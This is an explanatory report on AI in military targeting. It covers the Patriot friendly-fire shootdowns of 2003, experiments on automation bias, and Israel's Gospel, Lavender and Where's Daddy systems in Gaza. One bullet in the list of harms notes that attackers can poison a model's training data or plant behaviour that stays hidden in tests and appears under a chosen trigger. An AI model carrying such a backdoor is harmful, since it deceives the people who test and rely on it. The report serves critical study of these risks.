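# Military use of AI: the harms it can cause, and how testing and buying shape them

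## How militaries choose targets and where AI enters

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Soldiers often use the term "kill chain" for the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the damage. Intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders all take part. For a fixed site such as a bridge or a headquarters, they do most of their work long before an aircraft takes off.

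Artificial intelligence has entered nearly every step of targeting. US forces plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir, and they used AI in their operations against Iran in 2026. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes other systems in Ukraine, Russia, Israel, China, France and Britain. Most of these are AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets, weapons or plans to people, who decide whether to act.

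Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, and early versions followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check the calculation. Newer systems learn patterns from large sets of examples. They can handle messier data, such as drone video, but even their makers often cannot trace how they produced a particular output, which engineers call the black box problem.

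The newer tools also differ a lot from one another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to grouping them together in *Stop Saying "AI"*, because a criticism of one may not apply to another. Computer vision models label objects in images, and may mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Data-fusion software joins records about the same place or person. Scoring models rank people or sites, often by how closely they resemble known targets. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports and draft text, and may produce a fluent summary that omits the one report contradicting it.

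### From a record to a strike

The United States sets out its targeting procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that the Pentagon has since revised. The procedure has six phases, which staffs may run in parallel or repeat. In the first, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services in an operation, sets objectives and priorities and delegates powers of approval. AI plays little part in this phase. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, judge its use for such high-level aims to be more an aspiration than a practice, though AI-based war games may influence those aims indirectly.

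Target development comes next. Suppose satellite images show what may be military vehicles under cover at the edge of a town. An analyst opens an electronic folder on the site and records where it is, what it does for the enemy and why hitting it would matter. A computer vision model may have first flagged the shapes after searching more images than a team could look through. Data-fusion software adds intercepted calls, older database entries and posts from residents who have noticed unusual traffic. A scoring model then ranks the site. Models can also score people and nominate someone because their daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. The US Skynet programme searched data for patterns that would identify couriers for terrorist organisations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch the ranked list that the analyst finally sees, which gives a confidence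 level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry.

A high rank does not make the site a lawful target. Intelligence agencies may vet it by checking that it serves the function the analyst thinks it serves. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may also have civilian uses, because vetting everything would swamp the agencies. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. A board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. This step is called validation. Planners also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. The heads of the air, land and naval forces nominate targets from the validated lists, and the joint commander approves an order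 of priority.

In the 2018 arrangement, one national database held all these lists and copied its entries to hundreds of nodes around the world. Copying gives every node the same information, but it also spreads out-of-date entries, and a scoring model that draws on the database bases its scores on the same errors.

Weapons specialists then calculate which munition, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants, while certified staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Software can do much of this arithmetic. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's scenario, new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and recalculates the civilian damage. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance of losing the target against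 the added danger to people living nearby. Parts of the scenario already exist. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, software in Project StormCloud, a British demonstration in 2022, identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon should strike each one. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions.

The commander approves, rejects or amends the list, with legal advice. Where the likely civilian harm exceeds a limit for the region, the decision passes to the defense secretary or the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding such cases "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) warns that a casualty estimate from the weapons phase can still pull the commander's judgment towards it through anchoring bias, even when later information suggests otherwise. Language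 models can also affect the decision by condensing a thick folder into a short briefing, because a commander who reads only the briefing won't see what the model left out.

During the attack, crews and controllers run a shorter loop of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They confirm what the object is and where it is, recheck the legal and other restrictions, and must break off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. AI can help keep a moving vehicle in view. When a target appears without warning, staff may have to complete everything within the current day's operations, and a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly the whole loop with much less coordination. The same standards apply, but people know less about what they are attacking.

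After a strike, analysts assess whether the weapon hit, whether the site still functions, whether the strike harmed civilians and whether to strike again. Image-analysis models can help them compare before-and-after pictures faster. As early as 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged automation throughout the targeting cycle, but cautioned that staff should not rely on it in place of their own expertise and that it is poorly suited to rapidly changing information.

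### Where decision support shades into autonomy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. It is used in the attack phase, while decision-support systems can be used in every phase. If an autonomous weapon wrongly labels a civilian's car as a military vehicle, an error known as a false positive, it attacks the car unless something stops it. The same error by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the label and acts on it.

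The person who decides whether to fire is the main safeguard, and their working conditions affect how well that safeguard works. In the American Patriot air defence system's manual mode, an operator decides whether to fire at the object the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system engages on its own. The hardware is the same in both modes, so a label describing the level of human control may fit Patriot in one mode but not the other.

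A decision-support system can also come to function as an autonomous weapon with no change in its operating mode. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Time pressure makes it worse. An officer who reviews 20 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each. With 400 recommendations, the same officer has 72 seconds for each, enough to read a screen but hardly enough to look for evidence that the screen does not show. If the officer then approves nearly every recommendation, the software is in effect choosing the targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as using decision support as a de facto autonomous weapon, with an operator whose oversight is only nominal.

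US commanders reject the idea that they have reached that point. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes them distinguishing AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) likewise disputes the claim that humans have dropped out of targeting in the Iran campaign. Both are credible accounts of who holds the authority to strike, but only records of particular strikes can show whether the people with that authority had the time, evidence and standing to refuse. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out.

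### Three legal rules

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, binds commanders whatever tools they use. Three of its rules matter most in targeting.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object's status can also change, so its label can become outdated. For example, a school may become a military objective when troops occupy it and stop being one when they leave.

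Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Attackers may have to wait for a clearer view of the target, choose a smaller weapon, warn residents where surprise is not essential, or cancel the attack.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It applies only after an attack has satisfied distinction, meaning that the target is a proper one, and it covers the harm the attack would cause to others. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time.

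Geairon, in *Deciding under algorithms*, gives the case of an electrical substation that supplies both military forces and the civilian grid. A model of the grid can forecast how long the power would be out, which districts would lose it and how hospitals and water pumps would be affected. Suppose it correctly predicts a 36-hour cut affecting one hospital. If the substation powers a headquarters that is directing an assault that night, a commander might reasonably find the military advantage large enough to justify the cut. If the headquarters has a generator and would lose its lights for only ten minutes, the same cut would look excessive. Even an accurate forecast doesn't settle whether to strike, because someone still has to weigh the civilian harm against a military advantage that can't be measured on the same scale, and defend that judgment.

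Several armed forces have nonetheless used a casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike can go ahead without approval from a higher level. This makes some sense as an administrative rule about who must sign. Dorsey objects that officers come to treat the number as the legal judgment itself, and that software which produces casualty estimates quickly and in bulk strengthens the habit. Geairon also notes that data from war zones often miss improvised repairs and the informal routes by which aid arrives, so a model may understate the slow, indirect harm that it seems to measure.

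### The case for adoption

Armed forces have serious reasons to want these tools, most plainly that satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more than analysts can examine, so useful intelligence can go unread. Defence Industry Europe reported in March 2026 that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI sped up work during the Iran operations that had previously taken hours or even days, while people still made the final decisions. This is Cooper's assessment of his own command, and it covers speed but not accuracy.

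Air defence must be fast because an incoming missile may leave a crew a few minutes or less to respond, and a slow, careful review can end with the missile hitting a barracks or an apartment block. Autonomous weapons can also keep working where an enemy has jammed the link to their operators. Withholding a useful system therefore also harms people, though they are harder to count than the victims of a bad strike.

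Software is also attractive because it is consistent. It can check every proposed aimpoint against the no-strike list as thoroughly at the end of a night shift as at the start. It can also flag a missing document or an estimate that no longer matches the weapon. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* that the Army should match particular methods to particular steps and specify in doctrine where a human must intervene. He would exclude methods that cannot explain their results, since a commander has to justify the strike. He also reports that research on AI in targeting treats time as the most compelling measure of performance. That measure is awkward because a quick but mistaken strike scores well on it.

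AI might also save civilians. Better information about who is in a building, or which cable a hospital depends on, gives a commander reason to wait, change the weapon or choose another target. This argument is sound but incomplete. Even critics such as Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, accept that properly constrained systems could improve humanitarian outcomes, but they also cite reporting from Gaza, where systems that generated large numbers of targets appear to have contributed to greater civilian harm. The effect on civilians depends largely on whether a force uses the time it saves to check each target more closely or to strike more targets.

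### Kinds of harm

Seven kinds of harm recur in the incidents, experiments and disputes of recent years.

- Civilians die by mistake. The cause may be a false positive, an old record or a damage estimate that came out too low.
- Forces carry out more attacks and examine each one less. This can raise the toll even when accuracy improves. If a system halves the share of mistaken strikes from 10 to 5 per cent, but the number of strikes grows from 20 to 200, the mistakes rise from 2 to 10.
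- A force attacks its own side, or an ally, because a system has misidentified an aircraft or a unit.
- An enemy compromises the system. Intruders can corrupt the data from which a model learns, feed false signals to its sensors, or plant behaviour that stays hidden in tests and appears under a chosen condition. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments with advanced models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who infer that military systems could suffer them too.
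- A crisis between states escalates. A model may favour the move that wins the next exchange and neglect its political consequences, and faster planning on both sides leaves leaders less time to notice.
- Governments turn the tools on their own residents. Software that joins faces, messages and movements works on any population. Wood and colleagues describe Clearview AI, a company that gathered billions of face images from the internet and offered its recognition system to Ukraine in wartime.
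- Nobody answers for an error. Programmers, data suppliers, analysts and commanders each contribute a part, and no one may be able to reconstruct why the system produced its recommendation. The law still places responsibility on people, but an investigator needs a record of what they saw and how they weighed it. States have not even settled whether their duty to review new weapons for legality covers decision-support software, as Blanchard and Bruun observe.

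## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and experiments on trust in machine advice

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. An American pilot also fired on a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to his aircraft. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and its software sorts the objects on the radar into aircraft and various kinds of missile. The software used then followed rules that programmers had written, so it was not AI of the kind that learns from data. But the crews, like officers who now use decision-support systems, had to accept or reject a machine's label quickly, with little other information.

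The batteries did well at their main task. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that they had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles killed coalition troops or caused damage.

### The British Tornado

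In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the RAF board of inquiry's reconstruction of what happened next.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

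The crew then checked whether the object was friendly. Military aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which replies automatically to a coded radio query. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the equipment before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment had answered any query during the mission. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed to use them.

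A simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, might have saved them, since all coalition aircraft in Iraq used it, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. The limited communications also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

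The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they fired. The board judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

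US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew's check was weaker than it looked, because the software had already counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A single fault in the Tornado therefore affected both the software's label and the crew's check of it.

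### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no casualties, Central Command's spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot had done the right thing. He suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

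By then, commanders had become wary of letting Patriot fire on its own, as it does in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that after the Tornado's loss, commanders left the software in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready", a step meant to give people a chance to check again before firing. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, later led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns.

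The new arrangement failed on 2 April. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot software reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The order removed the last obstacle to firing, and two interceptors launched, killing White.

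Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command's investigators wrote that two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. A press report in the AI Incident Database says they also wrote that the command centre had mistaken the jet's path for a missile's. Hawley holds that electromagnetic interference had created a false track with no object on it, and that when the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, it found the F/A-18. The two versions may be compatible. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles, so White's jet may have helped to produce the false missile. If so, an IFF query could hardly have cleared the track, because no aircraft was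 on it to reply.

The time available to the command post is less clear than in the Tornado case. Central Command's investigators wrote that the staff had to launch quickly, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask a higher headquarters for permission. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

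After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing even in self-defence without its specific approval. This protected pilots, but in Hawley's view it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to have no ballistic missiles left for it to stop.

### Automatic modes, training and testing

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's design was poorly matched to the war it was used in. The operating procedure was largely automatic, as a heavy missile attack would require, and crews had learned to trust the software. In 30 days, however, the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, software that mislabelled just one flight in 10,000 as a missile would add about four false missiles to the nine real ones. By Hawley's count,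 two of Patriot's 11 actual engagements were friendly fire. A crew that believed every label would have been right most of the time, which helps to explain why crews did believe them.

The board also criticised the Mode 4 equipment, which had performed badly in many training exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It found that the links between Patriot and other air defence systems were much weaker than planners assumed, and that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". It wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

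Hawley traces the trouble further back, to the design of the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where a track is much more likely to be ambiguous. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. The 1991 Gulf War led the Army to change that policy, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step.

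In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode. But the Army then reduced its crews' experience and shortened their training, which leaned towards rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar argument about officers who approve nearly every recommendation. Hawley does not oppose automation itself, and writes that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

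According to Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. Ding blames the way the Pentagon bought software. Officials set the requirements first, contractors built to them, and soldiers tried the product near the end, when redesign was slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

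This explanation fits the broad missile criteria and the unreliable IFF well, but it fits less well for the missing Mode 1 codes and the delayed communications gear, which were failures of deployment. Ding also doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, given how little time and information they had. The RAF board, however, thought that a better picture of the airspace or a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado.

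Fixing a software fault too slowly can also kill people by leaving a weapon unable to fire. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran continuously for a long time. Ding notes that specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

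After 2003 the Army added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's labels, but misidentification still happens. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US jets over the Red Sea and hit one of them. Investigators quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that the ship's commander had "low situational awareness". Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. On 4 December 2026 another US aircraft wrongly targeted an American F-16, whose pilot ejected, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It is too early to blame software for these losses.

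### When the machine was right

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake in 1988, when the data from their combat system, Aegis, were largely correct. On 3 July, in the Strait of Hormuz, they mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis's altitude data showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. Ding points to the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane that was landing, so anyone who asked about the old number would have got data on the wrong aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz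 and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as one in which people rejected correct machine output. Ding's evidence suggests that the crew misread or never received that output, rather than distrusted it, so a clearer display would be a better remedy than more trust in the machine.

### Two experiments with aircraft silhouettes

Researchers call the rejection of good machine advice "algorithm aversion". They can measure it alongside automation bias by giving people advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

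Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. After their first answer, most received a recommendation and could change their minds. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

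Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey, all 25 or younger and with some university education.

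| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (easier rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent probability of following the bad advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

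Kahn and colleagues call the cadets better calibrated, meaning their trust came closer to what the adviser deserved. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it mattered little whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public hardly responded to either difference. Cadets were also keener on AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers, and more of them rejected than accepted the claim that AI is more accurate than people. Their military training and courses on AI may explain these differences, though the experiment could not test this. Cadets were also better at the task. The public's 52 per cent in practice is close to guessing between two answers, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to resist advice. The adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this, but not for the three years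 between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

The cadets sensibly took the description of each adviser's testing into account, but it didn't help them. The experimenters assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on such a description in real life depends on the testers having tested the system properly, and the Patriot crews had also heard that their system was reliable.

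The figures for rejecting good advice look less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say this analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519, which is close to the published total of 516 for this analysis. The public's total also matches the number of easier rounds with advice. Both totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the participant agreed with the AI from the start, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds would have counted as rejecting correct advice. This may largely explain the finding that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

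### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has tried machine advice on a larger task, drafting battle plans, in experiments called DASH. In remarks published by Osborn (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible, said the Air Force wanted to know whether AI was ready for this work, how much more development companies' tools needed and how good the results were. He said it was also worried that operators were receiving more data than they could absorb. According to Ohlund, by DASH-3, the last of three experiments in 2025, all the team's hypotheses had proved true, with varying degrees of improvement.

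He gave no figures for the tools' speed or for the share of their plans that experts judged workable, so his verdict amounts to an endorsement from the programme's own director. Judging the tools would require both figures, and the same figures for human planners working on the same problem. Even if a tool drafts ten plans in the time a staff drafts one, it is useful only if the staff can tell which of the ten would fail.

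### From a survey to a missile battery

The aircraft task is good at isolating one influence at a time. The cadets were randomly assigned an adviser, so any difference in their behaviour between two descriptions of the adviser must come from the descriptions. But the task is a poor guide to how often officers in combat would follow a bad recommendation.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a picture, but the Patriot crew could not see the Tornado. Their position was closer to the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their error rates because nobody could have verified the answer. Survey participants also lost nothing if they wrongly overruled the AI, whereas the Patriot crew believed that a missile might hit them within a minute or so if they held their fire.

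Trust also builds over time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with an erratic one. The survey's advisers were wrong about half the time, while the Patriot crew had seen their system work the day before. The survey also didn't cover errors of omission, where people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm.

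The biggest gap is the absence of the organisation around the officer. Cadets answered alone, and nobody had ordered them to believe the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even people with no bias of their own could make errors if procedures direct them to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their system in this way. The same caution applies to officers who plan strikes with Maven, or who had little time to review recommended targets in Gaza.

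Tests with trained crews on real equipment are closer to combat than any survey, and their results are less reassuring than the cadets'. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

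## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with a bombing campaign in Gaza. By 10 November the IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Three software systems appear in most accounts of how it found so many. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings to strike, Lavender scores people, and Where's Daddy signals when a marked person is at home. All three are decision-support systems, since people plan and order the strikes.

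Most public knowledge of how officers used these systems comes from +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All of them spoke anonymously. The Israeli military's own account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), was last updated in October 2026. It mostly sets out what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate on many points, though they contradict each other on a few.

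### Buildings: the Gospel

According to the IDF, the Gospel combines many separate datasets and directs an analyst to physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. The IDF's sources for targeting include satellite images, intercepted communications and informants. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post investigation, the Gospel also takes in estimates from other algorithms, and analysts can query it. The officers who spoke to +972 described the output as automatic recommendations to attack, many of them for the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

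The IDF requires an analyst to examine the basis of each suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. It gives no figure for how long this takes. A former intelligence officer told +972 that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it. Another source, who had worked in the army's target-production division, described working from a checklist without time to study a target in depth, and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

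Israel's military produced targets faster with the new system. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that staff had once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that these figures count targets, not strikes. But a shortage of targets had limited earlier campaigns. Intelligence sources told +972 that at 100 to 200 attacks a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it was still bombing after nearly two months.

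### People: Lavender

Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. According to the Jerusalem Post, sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address and phone number could raise a person's score. Innocent people also move and borrow phones, because the war has displaced most of the population.

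Computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as "positive-unlabelled learning" in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). The engineers start with confirmed examples of militants and treat everyone else as unknown, so the program measures how closely each person resembles the confirmed militants. The lack of confirmed examples of civilians also makes it hard to measure how often the program wrongly marks civilians.

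Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the total changed with the threshold. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included civil defence workers.

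Abraham reports that staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found the system 90 per cent accurate. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Officers checked only that a suspected junior militant was male, often by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for a single aircraft. The voice check catches the error when a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not when he has given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

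The IDF calls Lavender a database that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups. It says that staff cannot treat someone as a target just for being in the database, and that an analyst must always assess the person independently. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* reports that the IDF has also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with staff setting the threshold, and said it had found Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He also stressed that people made the decisions. The lecture shows that such a tool existed, but not how carefully officers used it in 2023.

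Some of the officers defended relying on Lavender. One of them, B., had lost people on 7 October, like everyone in the unit, and trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought it was worth spending an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person.

### What a 10 per cent error means

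The reported 10 per cent error is the share of the people Lavender marked who were marked by mistake. It is easily confused with the share of all civilians whom a system marks by mistake, but the two figures can be far apart, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 1,000,000 adults live in an area and 30,000 of them are fighters. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the civilians. It marks 27,000 fighters and 19,400 of the 970,000 civilians. Of the 46,400 people marked, 42 per cent are false positives, even though the classifier is right about 98 per cent of civilians. This happens because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to one, a similar imbalance to the one between friendly flights and enemy missiles around Patriot.

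The army's figure does not need this conversion, because staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked. To match that figure, the invented classifier could wrongly mark only about 0.3 per cent of civilians, or 3,000 people.

The figure is still weak evidence of how many civilians officers marked for attack. It applies only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample, which no outsider has audited. Suppose the officers in the example lower their threshold, so that the classifier finds 95 per cent of fighters but wrongly marks 4 per cent of everyone else. They mark another 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians, so 93 per cent of the newly marked people are false positives. The figure also depends on what staff counted as a correct answer. Abraham writes that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which may be looser than membership of its military wing. A civil servant could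 pass that check and still be a civilian in law. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked at the peak were errors, 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and the true number could well have been higher.

### Homes: Where's Daddy

Officers fed the names of marked people into Where's Daddy and similar tracking programs, which could follow thousands of people at once. When a tracked person entered the family home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. Abraham's sources said the army often attacked at night, with the whole family present, because people were easier to locate at home.

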